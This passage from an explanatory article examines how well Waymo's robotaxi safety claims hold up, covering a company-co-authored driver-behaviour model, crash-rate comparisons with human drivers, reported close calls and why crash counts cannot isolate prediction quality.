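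Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the other three at Delft University of Technology, so Waymo helps choose settings that affect how good its cars look. Peer review and the comparison with human data limit how far the model can differ from real behaviour. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can check it, but they can't check Waymo's results in the same way without the company's driving logs. An independent body could reduce the conflict of interest by fixing the settings in advance and applying them to every company's cars.

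A comparison that begins when a child steps out, with both drivers at 17 mph, can't show that a careful driver would have been going more slowly. Waymo says ReD can also model drivers who anticipate risks and avoid conflicts altogether, but the three validation tests cover only responses to a conflict that has already begun.

### Crash rates and close calls

Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million driverless miles (436 million kilometres) in Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, up to the end of June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* gives these differences from human drivers:

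| Type of crash | Difference |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Minor injury | 82% fewer |
| Involving pedestrians | 93% fewer |
| Involving cyclists | 86% fewer |
| Involving motorcyclists | 82% fewer |

Waymo also calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. If the 82 percent reduction applies to the same crashes, human drivers would have had about 1,030 and Waymo's cars had about 185.

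These differences are large, and the mileage is high enough that chance is unlikely to explain the overall injury figure. But the comparison is with average drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car could easily beat that average and still be less safe than a careful and competent driver. Carscoops suggests that the true advantage is even larger, because about 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported, while robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. That holds only if Waymo's human benchmark doesn't already correct for the missing reports.

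*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, June 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into events that mostly don't appear in such figures. The reporters reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, entered construction zones, drove into floods or got in the way of emergency crews. San Francisco residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

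Nobody can turn these complaints into a rate, because people report only some close calls and no similar collection exists for human drivers. Crash figures can't be used to dismiss them either, because they leave out cases where a pedestrian jumps back in time. Companies could count near misses from their own logs. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring them to report such events, but the bill failed to advance.

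It can also be hard to tell from a crash count who was responsible. In August 2026, an empty Waymo stopped suddenly in a Denver street and three human-driven cars crashed in a chain reaction, according to a CBS News report that Maxwell cites. Police cited one of the drivers for following too closely and found the Waymo not at fault. An unnecessary stop can still endanger the people behind, whoever is legally at fault.

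### Why crash rates can't isolate prediction

Robotaxis differ from human drivers in many ways besides prediction. They don't drink or look at phones, they have sensors facing in every direction, and their companies choose where they operate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 human injury crashes come from drinking, speeding or inattention, and 30 from misjudging what someone else will do. A car that avoided the first 70 would have a 70 percent lower injury crash rate even if it predicted people no better than a human driver.

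Good planning can also hide bad forecasts. In the merge, a car that always waits will rarely crash, even if it cannot predict whether the other driver will yield. In the Santa Monica collision, fast detection and braking may have reduced the harm without any forecast of a child behind the SUV. Waymo trains perception, prediction and planning together, so even its own engineers may find it hard to tell how much each contributed to an outcome.

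Comparing logged forecasts with what people then did would test prediction more directly, but it would not show how many crashes the forecasts prevented. Waymo could estimate that number by rerunning recorded conflicts with a weaker predictor, but the replayed road users could not react when the car drove differently.
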